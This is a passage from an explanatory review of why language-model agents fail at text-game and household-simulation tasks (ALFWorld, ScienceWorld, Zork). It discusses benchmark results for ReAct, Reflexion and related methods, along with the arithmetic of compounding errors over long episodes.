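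After the training in prediction, about three quarters of the model's own commands still failed, so the ability to predict what a command will do was not the main thing it lacked. Predicting the result of a command is easier than coming up with the command, because someone else has already chosen and worded the action.

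## Why do models fail at household tasks whose steps they can list?

Language models fail at ALFWorld's household tasks largely because they do not know how the simulator works, and its replies rarely help them learn this. Some also lose track of objects or search in unlikely places, although they could probably say where a mug is usually kept. Worked examples in the prompt help a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether the examples help a model reason or only give it something to copy.

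### The plan and the commands

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on the desk. Almost any language model can list the steps: find a mug, pick it up, wash it in the sink, carry it to the desk and put it down. If the mug is in plain sight, six commands are enough.

| Step in the plan | Command | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Find a mug | go to countertop 1 | On the countertop 1, you see a cup 1, and a mug 1. |
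| Pick it up | take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the mug 1 from the countertop 1. |
| Go to the sink | go to sinkbasin 1 | You arrive at sinkbasin 1. |
| Wash it | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean the mug 1 with the sinkbasin 1. |
| Go to the desk | go to desk 1 | You arrive at desk 1. |
| Put it down | put mug 1 in/on desk 1 | You put the mug 1 on the desk 1. |

The plan leaves out details that the commands require. Every object has a number, "take" must include the place the object comes from, and "clean" must name the sink. The agent also has to go to a piece of furniture before it can see or use what is there, and open closed drawers and cabinets to look inside. Some rooms have more than 50 places to search.

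Suppose the agent picks up the cup first, perhaps because a cup seems close enough to a mug, and then notices the mug. The agent can hold only one object at a time, but nobody has told it this.

| Command | Reply | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| take cup 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the cup 1 from the countertop 1. | – |
| take mug 1 from countertop 1 | Nothing happens. | The agent is already holding the cup. |
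| grab the mug | Nothing happens. | The wording is wrong, and the agent is holding the cup. |
| open countertop 1 | Nothing happens. | A countertop does not open. |
| take mug 1 from countertop 1 | Nothing happens. | The agent is still holding the cup. |

The agent sees only the first two columns. Since it gets the same reply whatever the reason, rewording the command is a sensible first guess, but repeating it when nothing has changed is not. The agent could find the rule by putting the cup down and repeating its second command. It could also type "inventory", which lists what it is carrying, but it would still have to work out why the cup mattered.

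When Cui and colleagues read ALFWorld transcripts for *TALES*, the most common failure they traced to the uninformative reply was that agents picked up an object loosely related to the task and did not realize they had to put it down before taking the one they needed. Even the best agents failed to infer rules of this kind. If asked for the best next command, such an agent would probably have suggested rewording the command to take the needed object, so this would not be a knowing-doing gap.

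The uninformative reply also hurts agents that have trained on the simulator. Shridhar and colleagues found that their agent, BUTLER, tended to repeat a failed command indefinitely because the reply gave it no reason to do anything else. When they let it try up to five alternatives after a failed command, its success rate in unfamiliar rooms rose from 22 to 37 per cent, although it had learned nothing new about household tasks.

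### Writing thoughts between commands

The best-known attempt to help prompted agents with such tasks is ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), which Lin and colleagues later adapted for ScienceWorld. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let a model write a thought in ordinary language whenever it would otherwise enter a command. If *A* is the set of commands and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses from

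*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

A command changes the simulated house and produces a reply. A thought leaves the house unchanged but stays in the model's context, where it can influence later choices. In ALFWorld, the model used thoughts to split the task into sub-goals, track which were complete, choose the next one, and suggest likely places for an object. For example, an agent looking for a spray bottle might write that the bottle is probably in a cabinet or by the sink, along with a plan to start with the first cabinet.

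Yao and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on 134 games in rooms that did not appear in the training set. For each of the six task types, they wrote three solved examples that included thoughts. Each prompt contained two of these examples, and using every pair in both orders gave six prompts per task type. They made a second set of prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same examples, so that the model would only issue commands.

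With its best set of prompts, ReAct completed 71 per cent of the games, compared with 45 per cent for commands alone and 37 per cent for BUTLER. Even the worst set of ReAct prompts, at 48 per cent, beat the best set without thoughts. The results by task show where the thoughts helped:

| Task | Games | BUTLER (%) | Commands only (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 24 | 46 | 88 | 92 |
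| Clean an object first | 31 | 39 | 42 | 58 |
| Heat an object first | 23 | 74 | 74 | 96 |
| Cool an object first | 21 | 100 | 67 | 86 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 18 | 22 | 72 | 78 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 17 | 24 | 41 | 41 |
| Reported overall result | 134 | 37 | 45 | 71 |

The overall results are lower than the averages of the rows weighted by number of games, which are 51 per cent for BUTLER, 63 per cent for commands alone and 75 per cent for ReAct. The rows for the two prompting methods appear to give the result of the best of six prompts for each task, while the overall result is for the single set of prompts that did best overall. BUTLER's rows are for six agents that each trained on one type of task, but its overall result is for one agent that trained on all six.

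Measured this way, the thoughts raise the success rate by 12 percentage points instead of 26. ReAct still outperforms BUTLER, but by less. This comparison is also fairer, since Yao and colleagues showed their model examples of the same type of task it was about to attempt. But ReAct's overall success rate varied from 48 to 71 per cent depending only on which two examples the prompt contained and in what order.

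Without thoughts, the model sometimes failed to divide the task into steps or lost track of the state of the room. In one game, it kept acting as if a pepper shaker were in a sink that did not contain it, although its context included a description of the sink. The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter for PaLM. When Yao and colleagues used thoughts that only restated the situation and what remained to be done, the best result fell to 53 per cent, and the model made more mistakes about where objects were likely to be and whether it had finished a sub-goal.

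The model may have done better partly because writing thoughts helped it use what it already knew about where pepper shakers are kept. But the examples with thoughts also contained more information than those without, because a person had written out how to divide up the task and where to look. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of thinking in words from the benefit of reading someone else's plan.

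### Changing the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested which parts of a ReAct prompt matter by changing the examples while keeping the games and the method the same. A later peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added prompts without thoughts.

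Some of the changes concerned the thoughts. One version gathered all the thoughts at the start of each example instead of placing them between commands. Another replaced them with generic advice to take a deep breath and work step by step, which contained nothing specific to the task. A third added two commands that failed with "Nothing happens".

Other changes made the examples less like the task. The researchers replaced 36 names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", but kept the original names in the game. They also replaced one or both examples with ones from a different type of task. The table gives success rates from the later version.

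| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5 Instruct (%) | GPT-4 (June 2023) (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Stock advice as thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Two failed commands added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
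| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One example of another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples of another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues attribute ReAct's success to the close match between the examples and the task, not to the position or content of the thoughts. In their view, this match lets a model retrieve and adapt a solution without reasoning one out.

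These results are strong evidence that ReAct's advantage does not carry over to every model. GPT-4 completed 42 of 60 games without thoughts but only 16 with them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also did somewhat better without them. Google has withdrawn PaLM, so nobody can check whether these changes would have affected the original model in the same way.

The claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters is less convincing for Claude 3 Opus, the model that did best with standard ReAct. Its success rate fell from 56.6 to 30 per cent when stock advice replaced the thoughts, a loss of 16 games out of 60. Smaller differences for this model and GPT-4 may be due to chance, because a single game changes the success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

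Every model's success rate fell below 7 per cent in the last row, where both examples were changed. But this change also removed information that the models needed. When the task was to clean something, the examples showed how to cool something instead. The model then never saw the command "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1", and it might have tried "wash mug" and received "Nothing happens". GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus maintained their success when one example of the right type was kept, as one would expect if the main problem were an unfamiliar command.

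This explanation cannot account for every failure. Verma and colleagues gave the Claude models extra instructions on how to write commands, and Claude 3 Opus's performance still collapsed. In another test, they gave GPT-3.5 Instruct examples of heating an object and then asked it to put an object somewhere. The examples showed the necessary commands, since heating tasks include picking up an object and putting it down, but the model's success rate fell from 18 per cent to zero.

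A similar test is harder to interpret. When GPT-3.5 Instruct had to put away two objects after seeing examples with only one, its success rate fell from 52 to 9 per cent. Bhambri and colleagues regard this as a failure to repeat a known procedure. The task required no new commands, but the model had to discover that it must carry the objects separately. Every successful example with two objects shows this, but an example with one object does not. A model that tried to pick up both at once would have got stuck, just as the agent with the cup did.

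The synonyms are better evidence that a model can fail to use information it has. The description of the room gave the correct names, such as "cabinet", so a model only had to use those instead of copying names from the examples. GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus mostly did, but GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never completed a task.

Bhambri and colleagues also found that 40 per cent of GPT-3.5 Instruct's thoughts, and about 80 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, led to a command that the simulator rejected. They describe this as an inability to put thoughts into practice, but the figures don't measure the knowing-doing gap, because the thoughts were not necessarily correct. Many listed every place in the room as somewhere to look next.

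### Success without worked examples

The agents in *TALES* received no solved examples, but they could type "help" to see ALFWorld's 13 forms of command.

| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| o1 | 28.3 | 80.1 |
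| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 15.8 |

With only 12 games, the difference between 75.0 and 83.3 per cent is one game per run. Still, the best agents completed most tasks without first seeing a similar one, so prompted agents do not always depend on close examples. These models were newer than most that Bhambri and colleagues tested, and the "help" command gave them the wording that an unsuitable example would have left out.

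GPT-4o's results show how much the set-up matters. It completed more than half of the games here, but Bhambri and colleagues report that it completed none in ALFWorld with any of their prompts. GPT-4o could do household tasks of the same types here, so it did not lack the knowledge to do theirs. Its failure on their tasks must come largely from the prompt format or the way the software handled its output.

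In ScienceWorld, where procedures are much longer but error messages give a reason, o1 did almost as well as the best model. In ALFWorld, it failed most of the time. The scores are not directly comparable because ScienceWorld gives partial credit, but a model that can manage ScienceWorld's experiments probably doesn't lack a plan for washing a mug. ALFWorld's uninformative reply is a plausible reason for the failures, though Cui and colleagues did not test o1 with better error messages.

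Weaker agents instead opened containers and handled objects that had little to do with the task until they ran out of steps, while the best agents went to likely places first. Some weak agents also tried to use furniture without first going to it, though most corrected this after typing "help".

These scores are from 2025. As a rough guide to newer models, GPT-6.1 chose correctly 95 per cent of the time when Li and colleagues had it pick single ALFWorld actions from a list. At that accuracy, it would complete only 74 per cent of six-step tasks (0.95⁶) if any wrong action made the task fail. The actual rate could be much higher because an agent can usually recover from a mistake, but having to word its own commands could lower it.

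### Hidden rules or unused knowledge?

Missing information about the simulator probably explains more of these failures than unused knowledge about housework. An agent can know how to wash a mug without knowing the exact form of a command or that it can hold only one object at a time. Common sense even suggests there is no such limit, since people can usually carry a mug and a cup at once. Researchers can easily supply the wording of commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, for instance, uses a prompt that lists ten forms of command at the start. Such a list would show an agent how to word the command for picking up a mug, but not that it must first put down whatever it is holding.

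An agent's first attempt to pick up a second object may fail because the agent does not know that it can hold only one. This explains a tenth failure less well, because by then the agent's context shows that it could pick up an object with an empty hand and has been unable to pick up another since. If the agent still does not try putting the first object down, it has failed to draw a conclusion from what it has seen. This is a weakness in reasoning, but it is a knowing-doing gap only if the agent can state the conclusion when asked.

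Knowing that the agent can carry only one object at a time would not prevent every failure. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the examples for two-object tasks necessarily showed this limit, yet PaLM completed at most 41 per cent of those games. Writing out its thoughts did not raise this figure. The tasks also require the agent to search twice and remember which object is already in place, so PaLM may have lost track of its progress.

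Searching in unlikely places is the failure most likely to involve unused knowledge. A model that opens every drawer in turn could probably identify the best one to try first if prompted, and ReAct's thoughts may have helped PaLM by making it write this out. The 12-point advantage in the task-by-task comparison is a rough estimate of how much this could matter for PaLM, but some of it must come from the plans that people wrote into the examples. GPT-4 performed worse with the thoughts.

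Two additions to the experiments would better separate the causes. Researchers could state the one-object limit in half of the games and compare completion rates between the two halves. They could also ask an agent separately what it should do next after it sees "Nothing happens". An agent that answered "put the cup down" but kept trying to take the mug would have a knowing-doing gap.

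## What goes wrong over a long episode?

In long episodes, models usually have a plan, but they explore too little, forget what they have seen, or repeat what has already failed. Researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks whose rules the agent has to discover, and found an inability to plan in only two. In 38 runs, the agent settled on a mediocre strategy without properly testing others. In 27, it had gathered the relevant information but later failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight. Many runs showed more than one of these problems.

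Using a fact in a game takes several stages, and a player can fail at any of them. In the invented game with the dark cellar, the player has to recall that a lamp gives light, keep track of where the lamp is, and remember the goal of exploring the cellar while fetching the lamp. The player also has to write a command that the parser accepts, read the reply, and try something else if the command failed. Only some of these failures can be knowing-doing gaps, since a player who has lost track of the lamp does not know the right next step.

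### Recalling a fact

*ReflexGrad* (2025) describes a scaffold that checks an agent's progress and tries to diagnose the problem when it stalls. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent completed 101 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. In 21 of the 33 failures, it did not work out which object it needed to use. For example, the scaffold detected that the food was not heating, but the agent did not infer that it should use the microwave.

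The paper attributes these 21 failures to missing world knowledge, but a model of this size can probably answer correctly when asked what a microwave does. If so, it had the fact as parametric knowledge and did not recall it when the task called for it. Giving the model a short quiz about household appliances would show how many of the 21 failures were of this kind.

In another eight failures, the agent knew the right action but did not reach the right object, such as a desk lamp in the bedroom, within the 55-step limit. The agent's problem was finding the object in time, although these failures might look like knowing-doing gaps in a table of results. In the last four failures, the scaffold misled the agent by giving it credit for irrelevant actions.

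### Tracking the state

The models in *TextQuests* had the full record of their game in context but still misremembered what had happened. In *Zork I*, models left a matchbook in the Atlantis Room and later believed they had dropped it in the Studio, which is in another part of the map. A model that goes to the Studio to fetch the matchbook is acting on a false belief, so the failure is in state tracking, even though the correct location is in the context.

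In *Wishbringer*, another Infocom game, most of the models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down. To get down, a model only has to find its earlier moves in the record, take them in the opposite order, and reverse each direction. For example, a player who went north, then up, then west would go east, then down, then south. *TextQuests* concludes that models have a fundamental difficulty building and using a mental map.

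This case avoids a weakness in Tsai and colleagues' questions about reversed paths in *Zork*, where some passages work in only one direction. In *Wishbringer*, the way down is the reverse of the way up. The models had no guarantee of this beforehand, since passages in such games often twist, but retracing their steps was the obvious thing to try first. It also carried little risk, because they could return to a saved position if it went wrong.

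The failure at the cliff is more plausibly a knowing-doing gap than the one with the matchbook, because any of these models could surely explain that you get back by retracing your steps. But a model can know this without recalling which steps it took. Researchers would have to stop a model at the top of the cliff and ask for its next move to tell whether it had forgotten its route or knew the way back but didn't take it.

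Cui and colleagues saw a similar loss of information in *Zork I*. Weaker agents tried to use objects they had seen earlier but that were not in the current room, especially late in a run.

### The chimney and the trap door

A player can also lose sight of the goal while dealing with an obstacle. Gerrits's *Playing With AI* prints part of a *Zork I* game played by Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Claude had the longer prompt, which told it to collect treasures and put them in the trophy case in the living room.

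Claude was underground in the Studio, where a chimney leads up to the kitchen of the white house. It was carrying too much to climb. It dropped a painting, then a bag, and tried again with only a sword and a lantern. This time it reached the kitchen. There it wrote that it should take its treasures to the trophy case, and that the sword was all it had to deposit.

Claude walked west into the living room and stood in front of the trophy case with no treasures. It decided to open the trap door in the floor before depositing anything, so that it could go back down later. After opening it, Claude decided to return to the Studio, collect the treasures and bring them up to the case. When it went down, the trap door crashed shut and someone barred it from above, so Claude was in the cellar and could not get back to the trophy case through that door.

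Claude's idea was to keep the route open, even though the record of the game showed that the same door had already shut behind it. Claude could still have carried some of the treasures up the chimney, but it did not do so in the steps that followed.

Gerrits presents the episode as reasoning that seems sensible but does not produce results. Some of it was sensible, since a player cannot climb down the chimney and the trap door was a reasonable way back to the treasures. The locked door also did not create a dead state. The more serious mistake came earlier, when Claude chose what to drop. It dropped enough to fit through the chimney, but it kept a sword and left the painting, which was a treasure. It therefore climbed with no treasures, although the purpose of the climb was to deliver them.

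Gerrits points out that players do not know in advance which objects count as treasures. This only partly excuses the mistake, because Claude soon referred to the objects it had left behind as its treasures.

The last part of the episode could be a knowing-doing gap. Claude wrote a correct plan, to fetch the treasures and bring them up, but did not carry it out. Gerrits did not separately ask Claude what to do when it was back in the cellar, so it may have forgotten the plan, or forgotten that the chimney was the way out. Gerrits also chose this episode as an illustration, so it does not show how often models make this kind of mistake.

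### Commands, replies and repeated failures

Once a model has chosen its next action, it still has to phrase the command in a form the environment accepts. The small model that Che and colleagues tested in ScienceWorld rarely did this, since most of its commands had no effect.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) tested a parallel case in web browsing by giving a model accurate high-level plans to carry out. The model completed only 38.5 per cent of them. Some of the trouble came from how actions had to be written, since invalid actions were common when the model had to write out each action and its target in full, and much less common when it could pick an action by its identifier. But 34 per cent of the actions changed nothing on the page. These results do not directly measure the knowing-doing gap, because a high-level plan does not specify which link to click next.

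After issuing a command, the agent has to work out from the reply what happened. *RPMS* (2026) describes an agent that stores a lesson after each type of failure. In ALFWorld, this agent tried to take a potato from a countertop while its hands were free and received "Nothing happens", a failure the system recorded three times. The stored lesson was that the agent must be at the right place and the container must be open. A countertop does not open, so the second condition cannot have been the problem. The reply did not identify which condition had failed, and the stored rule covered both.

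Clearer feedback does not always help. In 13 of the 47 failed runs in *OdysseyArena*, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite being told explicitly that they did not work. Cui and colleagues found that even some of the stronger agents in *Zork I* repeated failed commands or circled the same few places. In the web study, 10.4 per cent of failures came from taking the same action more than three times.

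The two explanations for this repetition seem to conflict. Gerrits suggests that models make too little use of their history. Earlier research found that language models use information poorly when it is in the middle of a long context, so a failed attempt from dozens of moves ago may have almost no influence on the next choice. *TextQuests* instead reports that models increasingly repeat actions from their history as it gets longer, which suggests that the history has too much influence.

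The same model might copy the form of an earlier command and also ignore the reply that followed it. Transcripts alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the model repeats itself in both cases. Telling them apart would require a controlled experiment that changes the history and records what the model does next.

### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable player will make mistakes if the game is long enough. Suppose that a model takes each step correctly with probability *p*, that its chance of success at one step does not depend on any other, and that a single mistake ruins the attempt. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability

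P(success) = *p*ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the average walkthrough lengths in *TALES*, which are about 6 steps in ALFWorld, 42 in ScienceWorld and 87 in Jericho.

| Probability that each step is right | 6 steps (%) | 42 steps (%) | 87 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 94 | 66 | 42 |
| 0.999 | 99 | 96 | 92 |

A model that is right at 99 per cent of steps in both environments would therefore do very well in ALFWorld but fail more than half of the Jericho games.

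Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls to some level *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of one half, *H* is about 14 steps when *p* is 0.95, 69 when it is 0.99, and 693 when it is 0.999. Raising *p* by less than one percentage point, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the manageable task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues point out that this kind of arithmetic, often used to argue that language models cannot handle long tasks, also gives a reason for optimism, since improvements too small to notice on a short test can make a large difference on a long one.

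The figures are a useful guide but a poor predictor of results in actual games. One reason is that the games in a suite differ in length. A model with *p* = 0.99 would complete two games of 17 and 157 steps 52 per cent of the time on average, compared with 42 per cent for two games of 87 steps, which have the same average length.

A more important reason is that players can repair most mistakes. A player who walks into the wrong room can walk out again. If only a share *u* of errors is fatal and the player repairs all the others, the formula becomes

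P(success) = (1 − *u*(1 − *p*))ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of completing 87 steps is 42 per cent if every error is fatal and 92 per cent if only one in ten is, as long as the step cap leaves enough time for the repairs. ALFWorld has no dead states, so *u* is zero and mistakes only use up steps.

Some mistakes end the episode. *RPMS* records one from ScienceWorld, where an agent had to melt water and entered the command "focus on stove". It received a score of −100, and the run ended before it had made any progress. The agent's idea of using the stove to heat the water was workable, but it misused the "focus" command, which it should have applied to the water.

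The ability to undo fatal mistakes helps stronger models more. *TextQuests* compared games with and without the option to return to a saved position. After 500 steps, the option had increased progress by more than 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 6 per cent for Grok 3 mini, probably because a model has to recognize a mistake before it can go back and correct it.

One false belief can also cause a series of errors, so errors are not independent. An agent that does not realize it has to put down the cup before it can pick up the mug will fail on the twentieth attempt for the same reason as on the first. o1 failed most of its ALFWorld tasks, though it had up to 100 steps for tasks that take about six. Bad luck at separate steps cannot easily explain this, because even if each attempt at a difficult step had only an independent 10 per cent chance of working, 20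 attempts would all fail only 12 per cent of the time.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that gives a model both the knowledge and the plan it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of these words, given one per turn. At each turn, the model has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total, and report the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the correct replies to "apple" and then "river" are 12 and −18.

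In one study, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have completed 15 turns without a mistake 86 per cent of the time.

The models became less accurate as the task went on, even when an early mistake was not counted against later turns. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

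They then tested two possible causes, the growing length of the context and the model's own earlier mistakes. They wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Three much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect in this condition.

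Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the number of errors in the history rose, including for the largest models. The task at turn 100 was the same in every condition, so the experiment is strong evidence that having their own mistakes in the history makes these models more likely to make another. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning". They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

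Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to favor correct answers over likely continuations. Or it may have helped that the software removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so they started each turn without it.

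In a further test, the model received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six words. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176, each with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Yet GPT-5 completed none of the 25 Infocom games without hints, so its trouble with those games cannot come mainly from an inability to carry out many simple steps.

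The experiment shows that a model can have everything it needs and still fail because the task is long, but it does not show a knowing-doing gap. Reporting the total is both the model's answer and its action, so researchers cannot compare the two. A wrong total is closer to a false belief about the inventory.

The effect could be smaller in a text game than with a running total, because the game's replies can show a player that something has gone wrong, whereas nobody corrected the totals. It could also be larger, because a game has many more possible actions and the player has to choose the next one.

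To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for ones in which an agent repeated its earlier mistakes until the attempt failed. They estimate that about 48 per cent of the failures in ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning, compared with 33 per cent in a shopping simulator and 20 per cent in a test for general assistants. In ALFWorld, however, an agent may repeat a command because the reply "Nothing happens" doesn't indicate what else to try. The 48 per cent probably includes some failures of this kind, and the researchers warn that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

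### Failures at the first step and failures that grow

Some failures would occur even in a short episode. The ScienceWorld agent that focused on the stove had made no progress when its run ended. Cui and colleagues describe command wording as a barrier to entry that keeps some weaker agents from making any progress. The *NetHack* players that left the dungeon did so near the beginning, at least two of them against their own stated conclusion. A knowing-doing gap can therefore appear well before a long history builds up. The tests by Li and colleagues also show that a model can fail to use facts it has even when making a single decision.

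Other failures become more common as the episode goes on. In *TextQuests*, models invented past events and got stuck in loops more often as the record grew, and Cui and colleagues saw agents rely on outdated facts mainly in later steps. A decline in play over time does not prove that length caused it, because the later parts of a game are often harder. Players who get that far have usually solved the easy puzzles, have more objects to keep track of, and may still be suffering from an early mistake.

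Length also doesn't seem to explain everything in a comparison of two models by Cui and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in ALFWorld and worse in the longer ScienceWorld tasks, but it did slightly better again in *Zork I*, which is longer still. Cui and colleagues suggest that its written reasoning helped it draw on memories of the game.

In the running-total experiment, every turn requires the same kind of lookup and addition, so the task doesn't get harder as it goes on. This makes it the clearest evidence that length itself can reduce accuracy, at least in models that answer without reasoning. The models get worse at keeping a correct total, but the experiment doesn't show whether they also become less likely to act on what they still know.

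These two kinds of decline can look the same in a game's score. Suppose that early in a game, a model names the correct action at 90 of 100 decision points and takes it at 81 of those 90. Late in the game, it names the correct action at 50 of 100 points and takes it at 45 of those 50. If it never takes the correct action without having named it, its wrong actions rise from 19 to 55 in every 100. But the knowing-doing gap is 10 per cent both times (9/90 and 5/50), so the model plays worse because it knows less about its situation.

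The studies of long games did not separately ask the models for the right action, so they cannot show whether the gap between knowing and doing grows over an episode. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same decision after a short history and after a long one, with the same facts in both, and separately asking it for the right action each time.

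## Do better prompts, memory or training close the gap?

Better prompts, memory and training all improve performance in interactive text environments, but researchers have rarely measured whether they narrow the knowing-doing gap. Training produces the largest gains, in one case raising a small model's success rate on ALFWorld tasks from 34 to 86 per cent. A higher score alone doesn't show that a model has become better at acting on what it knows, because it may also know more.

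Knowing what a remedy adds can still help explain why agents fail. For example, if a model improves after training that contained no information about which actions are right, it must already have had some of the ability it needed.

### Self-criticism between attempts

Reflexion, a 2023 method, lets a prompted agent retry a task it has failed. Before each retry, the model reads the record of the failed attempt, writes a note on what went wrong and what to do differently, and keeps the note in its context.

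Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments*, compared Reflexion with ReAct on all 30 ScienceWorld task types. Each attempt could last up to 150 steps, and Reflexion allowed up to four attempts. They also tested their own method, Sweet&Sour, in which the model writes down what worked each time it completes a sub-goal. The table gives average scores out of 100.

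| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | Sweet&Sour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 21.7 | 32.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24.8 | 27.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 45.3 | 54.6 |

Reflexion raised GPT-4o's average by 9 points, but the notes may not account for all of the gain, because a Reflexion agent also gets extra attempts and a reliable signal that it has failed. If a model completes a task 30 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in four attempts 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), even if it learns nothing. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of 271 ScienceWorld tasks, with no memory of earlier runs. It completed 54.6 per cent of the tasks in an average run and 66.8 per cent in at least one run. A fair test of the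 notes would therefore give a ReAct agent four attempts without them, which Lippmann and colleagues did not do.

Results for single tasks suggest that Reflexion's benefit depends on how much a failed attempt rules out. In one task about animals' lifespans, GPT-4o's score rose from 60 with ReAct to 100 with Reflexion. An agent that picks the wrong animal finds out that it was wrong and can pick another next time, without knowing any more about animals. A failed attempt at melting something rules out much less, and the score on that task fell from 11.8 to 10.0.

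The notes can also lower an agent's score. On a conductivity task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.4 with ReAct and 9.2 with Reflexion, perhaps because it misdiagnosed a failure and carried the mistake into later attempts. Lippmann and colleagues suggest another reason, that notes about failures don't preserve what the agent was doing right. When they removed the notes about successes from Sweet&Sour, GPT-4o's average fell from 54.6 to 44.9, about the same as with Reflexion. This is better evidence that the content of the notes matters, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But a note about a success can contain the exact wording of a command that worked, so it may give the model new information as well as remind it of information it already had.

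In a Jericho game, notes from earlier attempts can help even more. The game starts from the same position each time, so a command that earned points once will usually earn them again. The *Meta-TTL* agent that improved at *Balances* had this advantage. An agent that improves this way is building part of a walkthrough, so its progress is little evidence of whether it could act on what it knew at the start.

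### Facts about what objects are for

In *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games*, Chhikara, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ScienceWorld agents facts from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense knowledge. The facts described what an object can do or what people use it for, for example, that a box can hold things. They also tried giving the agents a list of the actions that had already earned points in the current episode.

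Four trained agents were tested on ten tasks. The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network and KG-A2C learn by playing, and KG-A2C also builds a graph of facts about the game as it plays. RoBERTa is a small language model that learned to choose the next command from a list. Swift is the small trained model from SwiftSage. It ran without its usual record of past actions unless the table indicates otherwise.

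| Agent | Nothing added | Facts about objects | Past actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance network | 18.1 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 18.6 |
| KG-A2C | 18.2 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| RoBERTa | 11.4 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| Swift | 27.9 | 30.2 | 24.7 | 31.3 |

The facts about objects helped in 25 of the 40 combinations of agent and task and hurt in 13. They helped more when they were relevant to the task. In an electricity task, Swift's score rose from 14.6 to 51.6 with both additions, though each one alone raised it by only 2 points. In the tasks about animals' lives, the facts from ConceptNet, such as that dogs can bark and guard, do not help an agent work out how long a dog lives.

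RoBERTa's result is the most relevant to the knowing-doing gap. The facts were too long for its input, so Chhikara and colleagues first trained it to answer questions about what objects are for, then trained it to play. After learning to answer more questions correctly, it played better. However, two of the ten tasks account for 90 per cent of the improvement in its average. They also didn't compare it with a copy first trained on irrelevant questions, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra training itself. A later experiment shows that this is a serious possibility.

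### A record of where things could be

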